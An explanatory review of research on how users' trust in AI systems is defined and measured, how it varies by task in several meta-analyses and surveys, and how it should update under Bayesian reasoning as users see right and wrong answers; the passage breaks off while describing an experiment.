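# How users' trust in AI systems depends on the task and on what they see the system do

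## What trust in an AI system is and how researchers measure it

Trust in an AI system is a user's attitude that the system will do what the user needs in a situation where it might fail. An AI system is any machine that uses an algorithm or a statistical model for work that usually takes human intelligence, from a route planner to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. In the 1970s, psychologists and human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, were already asking whether trust governs how operators use automatic controllers, much as it governs how people deal with one another.

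People's initial trust in a system depends on the task, and they revise it as they watch the system succeed or fail. Too much trust and too little both cause harm. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its vocabulary, opens with examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

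### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting an answer, following a recommendation or handing over a task. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and for Lee and See it is determined by what the system can actually do.

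A model borrowed from social psychology separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour directly, so an experimenter who sees a person follow a machine cannot conclude that the person trusts it.

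Many psychologists prefer Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This definition treats trust as an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude. Lee and See object that this makes trust hard to distinguish from other things that lead people to act. Their objection seems right for this subject, since much of what needs explaining is the gap between people's attitudes and their actions.

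An AI system can be more or less trustworthy than it seems, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Engineers can make a system more reliable, but users still have to infer its reliability from what they see. Lee and See sort the information users rely on into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Someone who has only watched a system's results bases their trust on performance alone, and Lee and See expect such trust to be fragile. Everett and colleagues add that people also judge whether a system is ethical and sincere. They cite autonomous weapons, which many people distrust however efficient the weapons might be.

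Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on an AI system, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust requires parties who can bear each other good will or honour a commitment, and a program can do neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they should. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The philosophers may well be right, and their argument bears on who should answer for a system's failures, but people still have the attitude that researchers are trying to measure.

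### Three layers of trust

Researchers usually sort the sources of a user's trust at a given moment using Hoff and Bashir's (2015) three-layer model. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes the model as an extension of Lee and See's work.

*Dispositional trust* is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. It overlaps only partly with the tendency to trust people. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two in England, and weaker ones in Germany and Singapore.

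*Situational trust* depends on the circumstances in which a person uses a system. Some are external, such as the type of system, the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk. Others are temporary states of the user, including mood, self-confidence and knowledge of the subject. For example, a programmer may trust the same coding assistant differently when tired and facing a deadline than on a quiet morning.

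*Learned trust* comes from knowledge of the system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Users bring initial learned trust to their first encounter with the system, based on the brand's reputation, experience with similar products, and some idea of how the technology works. Dynamic learned trust forms during use. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) applies this model to AI assistants that restructure program code. It describes a feedback loop in which programmers see how well the assistant restructures the code, which changes their dynamic learned trust and therefore how much they rely on the assistant next time.

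A person's general disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as they gain experience, according to Lee and See's reading of research on trust between people. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of people and service robots, cites earlier findings that people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation also trust a particular system more, both before and during use. But a trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but this is a guess that needs testing.

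People's trust in a system they already use seems to depend most on its performance. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, who compared factors in the robot, the person and the environment and found that the robot and its performance were most strongly associated with trust.

### Calibration

Users' trust in an AI system, or their reliance on it, should match how well the system performs on the task at hand. This match is called calibration. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. For a single output, four outcomes are possible, because the output can be right or wrong and the user can accept or reject it.

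| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts 90 of the answers. The user seems to trust it slightly too much, having accepted ten more answers than were right. But the number of mistakes the user made depends on which ten answers they rejected, and the totals don't show that. The table below counts each wrong answer accepted and each right answer rejected as one mistake.

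| What the user rejects | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wrong answers | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten answers at random (average) | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 26 |
| Ten right answers | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Nothing | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first three users all accept 90 answers, but one makes three times as many mistakes as another because they differ in discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The user who rejects at random also does worse than someone who accepts everything, because most of the answers are right and a random rejection usually discards one of those. When accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, rejecting answers helps only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong. When accepting a wrong answer is far worse, as with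 a drug dose, rejecting can help even if most of the rejected answers are right.

A user who accepts as many answers as the system gets right may still judge individual answers badly. If the system gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who accepts 80 might reject 20 right ones and accept all 20 wrong ones, making 40 mistakes.

Lee and See define *resolution* as how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes the user's trust. They define *specificity* as the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. A user whose trust has low specificity and who has seen an assistant write good summaries will trust its arithmetic about as much, even if the arithmetic is bad.

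Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Reviewing earlier work in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) describe two types of error it produces: errors of commission, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the user misses something important because the system did not flag it. Only errors of commission fit neatly into the two-by-two table. In an error of omission there is no output to accept or reject, so a researcher who scores only accepted and rejected answers will miss it. Everett and colleagues cite simulated flight tasks in which people who received AI recommendations made more errors of both types than people who worked without them.

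### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking users about it, often by having them rate their agreement with a set of statements. This method is inexpensive and asks about the attitude directly, but the questions depend on how researchers define trust, and they disagree about the definition. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that used questionnaires with several items. Thirteen studies started from Mayer's definition, two started from Lee and See's framework, and thirteen stated no clear definition. Some researchers asked only about competence and reliability, while others also asked about care and benevolence, so two studies that both report "trust in AI" may have measured different things.

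A trust questionnaire's long use doesn't guarantee its quality. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) assesses one questionnaire for research on people and robots and scores it 46% on a checklist of good practice. The questionnaire's developers used factor analysis, a statistical check on which items belong together, but never defined trust. Everett and colleagues describe a widely used scale that combines "The system is reliable" with "The system has integrity" in a single score. Someone who thinks a system is competent but its makers are dishonest would get a middling score, as would someone with no strong opinion.

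Survey respondents may not distinguish between concepts that theorists separate, even when the questions are carefully worded. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score from an AI model, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image regions that had influenced it. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its quality. They had great difficulty telling the three apart. Asking three similar questions in a row may encourage similar answers, so this is weak evidence about what people can distinguish in ordinary life, but it suggests that a rating of "trust" may also reflect judgments of trustworthiness and quality.

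To judge calibration, researchers also need something to compare a trust rating with, because four out of five on an agreement scale does not correspond to any particular accuracy. Ventura and colleagues therefore compared both case-by-case ratings and scores from an overall trust questionnaire with the model's measured performance, including its performance on the cases each participant saw. In a 2023 survey of the field, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can say about attempts to improve it.

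### Measures of behaviour

The alternative is to watch what people do. When the answer is a number, researchers often use weight on advice. The user makes an estimate, sees the system's advice and makes a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a user first values a house at $300,000, the system advises $400,000 and the user settles on $350,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, and 1 means that the user adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the system had advised $301,000 and the user had settled on $303,000, the weight would be 3. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice or from one in which half ignored it and half adopted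 it fully. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. Everett and colleagues note that other researchers call the same movement towards advice persuasion rather than trust.

For questions with fixed options, researchers measure how often users switch to the system's answer after first giving a different one. A user who disagrees on 20 questions and switches on 12 has a switching rate of 60%. The rate excludes questions on which the user and the system initially agreed, even if both were wrong. It also doesn't distinguish switches to a correct answer from switches to a wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side of a disagreement is right, so a researcher who knows the correct answers can count the two kinds of switch separately.

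Both measures require users to commit to an answer before seeing the system's. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which this step reduced over-reliance. Laboratory studies that use it may therefore find users more independent than they would be in an office where the AI's answer appears first.

Binary delegation is a simpler measure, in which the user either hands the task to the system or keeps it. This resembles many real decisions, but it doesn't distinguish users who slightly prefer the system from those who strongly prefer it. The choice also depends on the alternative to the system. Researchers speak of algorithm aversion when people prefer a human to an algorithm for the same task, and of algorithm appreciation when they prefer the algorithm. People may also delegate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a die-rolling task that Everett and colleagues describe, people were more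 likely to behave dishonestly when they could leave the decision to an opaque algorithm, which looks more like avoiding blame than trusting the algorithm.

Willingness to pay gives a finer measure of trust. Researchers find the highest price a person would pay for the system's help, and can ask again after the person has seen an error. Suppose a person earns a reward *V* for a correct answer, believes the system is right with probability *q*, and expects to be right alone with probability *p*. If they care only about average earnings, they should pay at most (*q* − *p*) × *V*. With a reward of $10, a *q* of 0.8 and a *p* of 0.6, that is $2. A *q* of 0.9 and a *p* of 0.7 also give $2, so the price measures how much better than themselves the person thinks the system is, not how accurate they think it is. Real bids also depend on how much people dislike risk and what they think software should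 cost.

Economists also measure trust with the trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Some researchers have used an AI system as the second player. Everett and colleagues doubt that the result then means the same thing as it does between people, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does.

### When stated trust and use come apart

People's stated trust in a system often does not match their behaviour, because many other things also influence what they do. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk is too high. They also describe people who use systems they say they do not trust. In a cross-cultural preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar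 amounts after advice from either.

A larger, national survey shows a similar gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Of these adults, 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Another 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever".

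At least 30% of adults had used AI for research without trusting it most or almost all of the time. Quinnipiac did not report trust separately for people who use AI for research, so this minimum assumes that all of the 21% with that level of trust were among the 51% who had used it for research. Trust also did not rise as research use grew. In the trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026), research use rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share with that level of trust went from 22% to 21%.

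The contrast is not necessarily a contradiction, although one of the university's computer scientists called it one. A person can use a chatbot to get started on a topic, expect it to be wrong now and then, and check anything important. The poll results don't show which people did this and which doubted AI in general but accepted its answers anyway, because the interviewers asked whether people had ever used AI for research but not what they did with the results.

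The wording of the question probably matters as well. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while about 35% trusted it at least a fair amount, well above Quinnipiac's 21%. It is easier to report a "fair amount" of trust in AI than to report trusting its information most of the time. Neither pollster asked about a particular task, so respondents who would trust AI with a recipe but not with a tax return had to give one answer covering both.

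## How the kind of task shapes trust before any result is seen

People expect an AI system to be good at some tasks and bad at others before they have seen it do anything. This is what Hoff and Bashir call initial learned trust, and much of it comes from the task rather than the particular product. Researchers have mostly studied it indirectly, by describing a task that an algorithm or a human could do and recording which one participants prefer.

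For several years, the results seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants numerical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, whether they were making estimates about a picture or forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction. Other psychologists had reported the opposite, especially among people who had just seen an algorithm make a mistake.

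Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, proposed that people's preference between algorithms and humans depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective. An objective task depends on measurable facts, and a subjective one on opinion or intuition. Participants trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, but describing a task so that it seemed more objective raised their trust. A person's starting trust therefore depends partly on how they think about the task, which can differ between people. Logg and colleagues' results on romantic attraction don't fit this account well, because they found algorithm appreciation for a task that few people would call objective.

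### Capability and personalization

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *AI aversion or appreciation?* and tested it with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies. They argue that people choosing between an AI system and a human consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether the task calls for personalization, meaning treatment that fits the individual's circumstances. On their account, people prefer the AI only when it seems more capable and personalization seems unnecessary, and otherwise prefer the human.

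MIT professor Jackson Lu, one of the co-authors, attributes the second condition to people's wish to see themselves as unique. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), he says people see AI as impersonal and doubt that it can understand their situation, even if it was trained on a wealth of data.

Qin and colleagues collected 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 "decision contexts", such as cancer diagnosis. Coders rated each context for how capable AI seemed and how much personalization the task needed. The researchers then compared people's preferences across the four combinations of high and low ratings.

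Cohen's *d* measures preference here as the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the spread of individual responses. A positive *d* means people favoured the AI. When the AI seemed more capable and the task was impersonal, *d* was 0.27. For the other three combinations of perceived capability and type of task, taken together, it was −0.50.

Neither effect is large. Suppose one randomly chosen person rates the AI and another rates the human. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that the AI gets the higher rating is Φ(*d* ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 58% when *d* is 0.27 and 36% when it is −0.50, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

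The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports three robustness checks, each with separate figures for all four combinations. The researchers removed eight outliers in one check, divided the contexts at the median of the coders' ratings in another, and in the third dropped studies that scored below the median for quality, judged by practices such as preregistration and attention checks.

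| How the task seems | Example | *d* without outliers | *d* with median split | *d* in better studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, impersonal | Forecasting a product's sales | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| AI more capable, personal | Diagnosing skin cancer | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| AI less capable, personal | Psychotherapy | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| AI less capable, impersonal | Running an experiment with human participants | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

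The sales, skin cancer and experiment examples come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. It lists therapy among the contexts where people want someone to recognise their circumstances, but placing therapy in the "less capable" row is an assumption. The checks use at most 414 effect sizes from about 38,000 people, fewer than the headline totals, so the pattern deserves more weight than any single value.

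The pattern is more lopsided than the framework requires. On impersonal tasks, the gap between AI that seems more capable and AI that seems less capable is 0.74 to 0.90, depending on the check. On personal tasks, the gap is close to zero, from −0.07 to 0.05. If these comparisons are sound, a company that persuades patients that its diagnostic system beats doctors may gain very little, because the patients' objection isn't about accuracy. This conclusion is tentative because the row for personal tasks at which AI seems better rests on only 12 to 23 samples, and the rows come from different studies, so the tasks may also differ in other ways.

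"Aversion" is also a slightly misleading word for half of the table. Someone who picks a person to run an experiment because they think an AI system would do it worse is choosing what they believe is the better option, even if they have the facts wrong. With skin cancer, by contrast, people may accept that the AI is more accurate and still want the doctor. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake either, since patients want more from a doctor than an accurate diagnosis. Rejecting AI is harder to defend for film recommendation, which MIT Sloan puts in the same category as skin cancer. Recommendation software exists to tailor suggestions to the viewer, so people who reject it as impersonal seem to be misjudging what it does.

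The same task can also seem personal to one party and routine to another. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking CVs as an impersonal job that AI does well, while the applicants consider their applications very personal. This is a problem for the method as well as for employers. The coders rated each context, but the participants in the original studies, who can no longer be asked, may have seen the task differently.

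After removing the outliers, Qin and colleagues expected 80% of true effects in the favourable category to lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so some impersonal tasks at which AI seems better would still produce mild aversion. Their tests for publication bias gave mixed results for the other three categories. Lu claims that capability and personalization account for much of the variation, but not that they are the only things that matter.

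### What happens to the objective-subjective distinction

Qin and colleagues checked whether people simply trust AI with analytical work, which would make the framework needlessly complicated. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of the 93 contexts involved, and the researchers reran the analysis with these ratings in place of the original ones.

People should have shown appreciation for AI in analytical tasks that needed little personalization, but *d* was −0.20. When the researchers analyzed capability with emotion instead of personalization, how emotional a task was made little difference once capability was taken into account. People were roughly neutral about AI that seemed more capable, whether the task was unemotional (0.07) or emotional (0.18), and averse to AI that seemed less capable in both cases (−0.53 and −0.50).

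A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), found results in the same direction. Across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, the average *d* was −0.21. Its statistical output, posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*, gives averages of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37).

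This doesn't refute Castelo and colleagues. Only 69 of the 440 effect sizes came from subjective tasks, and a comparison across studies is a less precise test than an experiment in which researchers describe one task in two ways. Castelo and colleagues also reported that people believe algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks need. Perhaps people mostly took "subjective" as a sign that a machine would do the job badly. If so, the distinction between subjective and objective tasks was a good rough guide to how well people thought AI could do them, and it should matter less for any subjective task that people come to think AI does well.

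### How the three meta-analyses compare

Zehnle and colleagues sorted studies by the area in which people would use the AI. Their posted output gives these averages:

| Area | Effect sizes | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
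| Legal and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Transportation | 7 | −0.80 |

Only social welfare and the legal category differ reliably from operations and management. The transportation figure is the most striking but the least certain, since it is based on only seven effect sizes. The healthcare effect is milder than the field's reputation would suggest. In *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from her business school, Esade, Ana Valenzuela describes the most negative areas as high-stakes. That is a reasonable description of the table, but when the researchers rated the stakes of each task directly, the difference between high (−0.28) and low (−0.17) stakes was not statistically significant.

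Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with more than 119,000 people and found an average *d* of −0.15. Holding other features of the system, task, user and study constant, they estimated that acceptance fell by 0.20 when a task involved moral judgement and by 0.23 when it involved sensitive personal data. It rose by 0.48 when people saw the AI as more capable than humans. Neither the type of user (professional or consumer) nor possible harm to people other than the user made a clear difference to the overall level of acceptance.

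All three teams found that people's reactions vary greatly from one study to the next. Li and colleagues report individual effects from −2.04 to 1.53. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study would usually fall between −1.20 and 0.78, a range that covers both strong aversion and strong appreciation. An average of −0.15 or −0.21 is therefore a poor guide to how people will react to AI on a particular task, and "people distrust AI" does not summarize either result well.

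The teams also agree that perceived capability matters. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.53 when a study presented the AI as worse than the human, −0.23 when it presented them as equal and −0.11 when it presented the AI as better. The last figure was not reliably different from zero, so those studies showed neither clear aversion to the AI nor clear preference for it. This may still be consistent with the appreciation that Qin and colleagues found. If the studies with superior AI covered both personal and impersonal tasks, the framework predicts that aversion on one kind of task would offset appreciation on the other.

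The papers differ more on which other features of a task matter. Qin and colleagues point to personalization, Zehnle and colleagues to the area of use, and Li and colleagues to morality and privacy. These explanations are hard to separate because the features tend to occur together. For example, a decision about someone's welfare benefits is personal, morally weighty, and draws on private data. A meta-analyst who codes only one of these features will attribute the effects of the others to it. Li and colleagues could not code personalization at all because the original studies didn't provide enough information.

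The posted output contains the closest thing to an independent check on personalization. If people reject AI because it can't treat them as individuals, they should mind less when a system shows that it can. The average was −0.13 for AI that recognised the user's uniqueness and −0.24 for AI that did not. The difference was in the direction Qin and colleagues would predict, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.19).

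The teams contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses, averaging −0.83 across 13 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant service robots as an example of tangible AI, and letting a robot bring a plate to the table requires much less trust than letting one drive a car. Different mixes of robots might explain the conflict, but the evidence does not yet support a general claim about physical form.

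People also care how much the system does on its own. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy and −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out a task itself than when it only gave advice. Expected trust can therefore differ even when the subject is the same, since a program that suggests an investment requires less trust from the user than one that makes it.

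Agreement among the three teams is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments, because the teams searched much the same literature and probably share many studies. Some of those studies measured trust after people had seen results. Qin and colleagues included the 2015 experiments on aversion after people had seen an algorithm err, along with other work on reactions to erring algorithms. The averages therefore mix first expectations with some learning from experience.

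### Imagined choices

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a choice. Of the 287 effect sizes that Li and colleagues analysed, 280 came from hypothetical scenarios. Of the 440 that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, 21 came from field settings, and 52 came from studies in which participants had a material reason to choose well.

Questionnaires could exaggerate aversion to AI because participants can choose the human doctor without the three-week wait or fee they might face in life. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra for good performance, which suggests that some people drop their objections to AI when an error would cost them money. Zehnle and colleagues likewise conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic.

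But that conclusion is stronger than the individual comparisons in their posted output support. Aversion was slightly milder in studies with real incentives (−0.16 against −0.22) and in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23). It was slightly stronger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and when participants saw or heard something richer than text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of the four differences was significant.

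There is also evidence that questionnaires can overstate how favourable people are to AI. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes when other features were held constant, although the two were about the same in a simple comparison. They count an intention to use AI as behaviour, so this is not a clean test of what people do. Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Hypothetical studies are probably good enough to rank tasks by acceptability, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many people will use a system.

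### Preference is not a level of trust

All three meta-analyses measure the difference between responses to the AI and responses to the human, so their results don't show whether a preference for AI comes from high trust in AI or low trust in the alternative. For example, someone who would trust an AI system 6 out of 10 with a diagnosis and a doctor 9 out of 10 counts as averse to AI. A second person who would trust the AI 3 out of 10 and an unqualified friend 2 out of 10 counts as appreciating AI, despite trusting it half as much as the first person does.

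Aversion to AI seems to depend on whether the alternative is a human expert. In Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect size was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. Four-fifths of the effect sizes compared AI with an expert. Much of the aversion in this literature may therefore be respect for experts, and we could infer little from it about people whose realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search or their own guess.

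The results also depend on how researchers present the comparison. When each participant judged both the AI and the human, the average was −0.38, twice the −0.19 found when each judged only one. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation when participants judged only one, but Li and colleagues found no difference. People seem to notice what the AI lacks more readily when they can compare it with a human. Most chatbot users see only the chatbot, so the separate judgements may be a better guide to how they respond.

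### Trust in a chatbot, task by task

A more direct approach is to ask people how much they trust one system with each of several tasks. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students, 77 of them in computer science, and interviewed four. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT for eleven tasks from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

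| Task | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 |
| Explaining | 3.02 |
| Coding | 3.01 |
| Editing | 2.94 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 |
| Writing | 2.79 |
| Translating | 2.73 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 |

Even the most trusted task barely reached the middle of the scale, and the differences among the top three were negligible. But the same people's trust in the same product differed by most of a point between summarising and finding sources.

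The objective-subjective distinction doesn't fit either end of the table. Finding sources is a highly objective task, since a reference either exists or it doesn't, yet the students trusted ChatGPT with it least. Entertainment, which is a matter of taste, came next to last. Perceived capability explains the low score for sources much better. One interviewee, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information but lost confidence when he looked up its references and found they didn't exist.

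His story also shows why these ratings are not purely first expectations. About two-thirds of the students had used ChatGPT for summarising and for coding, and fewer had used it for translation, entertainment or finding sources. Students may use it most for tasks where they already trust it, or successful use may have built their trust, and we can't tell which from a single survey. Frequent users reported more overall trust than infrequent ones (3.43 against 2.85), but this trust could likewise be a cause or a result of their use.

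The interviews suggest that trust also depends on how easily the user can check the result, a feature that none of the three meta-analyses isolates. A computer science undergraduate trusted ChatGPT with debugging "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug", but would not trust it to write more than 30 or 40 lines of code. He may not have expected the debugging to succeed very often, but he was willing to try it because a failure would be obvious and do little harm. When users can't read the language they are translating into, they can't tell a fluent mistranslation from a good translation. That might help explain why translation scored below coding, although the survey did not test this.

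The students' overall trust in ChatGPT was a poor guide to how much they trusted it for particular tasks. Overall trust averaged about 3.2, higher than trust for any of the eleven tasks, though the comparison is rough because the two questions labelled their scales differently. Overall trust was also at most modestly correlated with trust for individual tasks. The strongest correlation was with finding sources (0.31), and there was almost none with summarising (−0.04), the task with the highest average trust.

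Bouyzourn and Birch interpreted the link with sources as a sign of automation bias, because ChatGPT was known to get citations wrong. But they didn't observe anyone accepting a false reference, and most students gave sources a low rating. A simpler explanation is that only people who trust ChatGPT highly extend that trust to its weakest task. The sample came from one university and was two-thirds computer scientists, so the ranking may not hold for the public. Still, the weak correlations add to the doubts about national polls that ask about AI in general.

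### When a task changes place

People's views of what AI can do have changed, so a ranking of tasks by trust can go out of date even if people still decide whether to trust AI in the same way. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, the average *d* was −0.33 in studies from before 2010, −0.47 from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Nearly all of the change came in the last period, although Esade calls it a steady decline in resistance. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year with other features held constant.

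Some of this may reflect changes in what researchers chose to study. Zehnle and colleagues' sample also offers little evidence about people who now use chatbots every day, because its newest studies date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Qin and colleagues' project has a related problem, because its coders rated AI's capability in each context after the original experiments were over, and some of those experiments were more than twenty years old. A participant in 2000 may have thought much less of a computer's abilities than the coders did.

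The framework could still hold after such changes. If people come to believe that AI can run an experiment well, that task moves into the category where they prefer AI. For personal tasks, the framework predicts that better performance will not be enough to make people prefer AI. The recent figures in the posted output are at least compatible with that. In studies from 2020 onwards, participants rated AI's performance and competence about level with humans' (an average of 0.02), but they liked AI less (−0.17 for emotional responses) and were less inclined to use it (−0.19 for behavioural responses).

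## How trust moves as users see right and wrong answers

After using an AI system a few times, people can judge it by its results as well as by the kind of task. What they learn depends on whether they get ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the system about whether its answer was right. A programmer who runs a suggested fix gets this feedback within seconds, while someone who asks a chatbot about medieval law may never get it. Experiments that reveal the correct answer each time show most clearly how people respond to right and wrong answers, because nobody has to guess whether the system was right.

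### How much one result should change a belief

Researchers need a standard before they can say that users change their minds too much or too little. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The user's prior belief is their estimate of the system's accuracy before they see a result, and their posterior belief is the estimate afterwards. If the system's accuracy on the task is fixed and each result is independent of the others, result number *t* should change the estimate by

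step = (*f* − *m*) ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is the estimate just before the result. The weight of the prior, *n*₀, is how many past results the user's starting estimate counts as. Someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 10 is as sure as if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them right.

If the system's first answer is wrong, this person's estimate should change by (0 − 0.7) ÷ 11, a fall of 6.4 percentage points. The table shows the estimate after each of five wrong answers in a row, alongside the estimate of a user who makes only half of each adjustment.

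| Wrong answers seen | Bayesian benchmark | User who moves at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 46.7% | 58.3% |

After five failures, the benchmark expects the system to be wrong more often than right, while the slower user still expects the opposite.

Some reactions that look like biases follow from the formula. If the estimate starts at 70%, a first wrong answer lowers it by 6.4 points, but a first right answer raises it by only 2.7, because the user already expected the system to be right. Each result also counts for less as *t* grows, so early errors should cause a larger immediate drop than late ones. But the order of the results should not affect the final estimate. Five wrong answers and five right ones bring it to 60% whichever five come first.

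The benchmark depends on its assumptions. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people don't know how a system produces its outputs, there is no single correct Bayesian response unless we assume something about what they think the system is doing. The formula also treats all errors alike, although users may infer more from a failure on an easy question than from one on a hard question.

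### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 US adults, who each did three tasks with the same AI assistant. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials per task, for 7,200 trials in all, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

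On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

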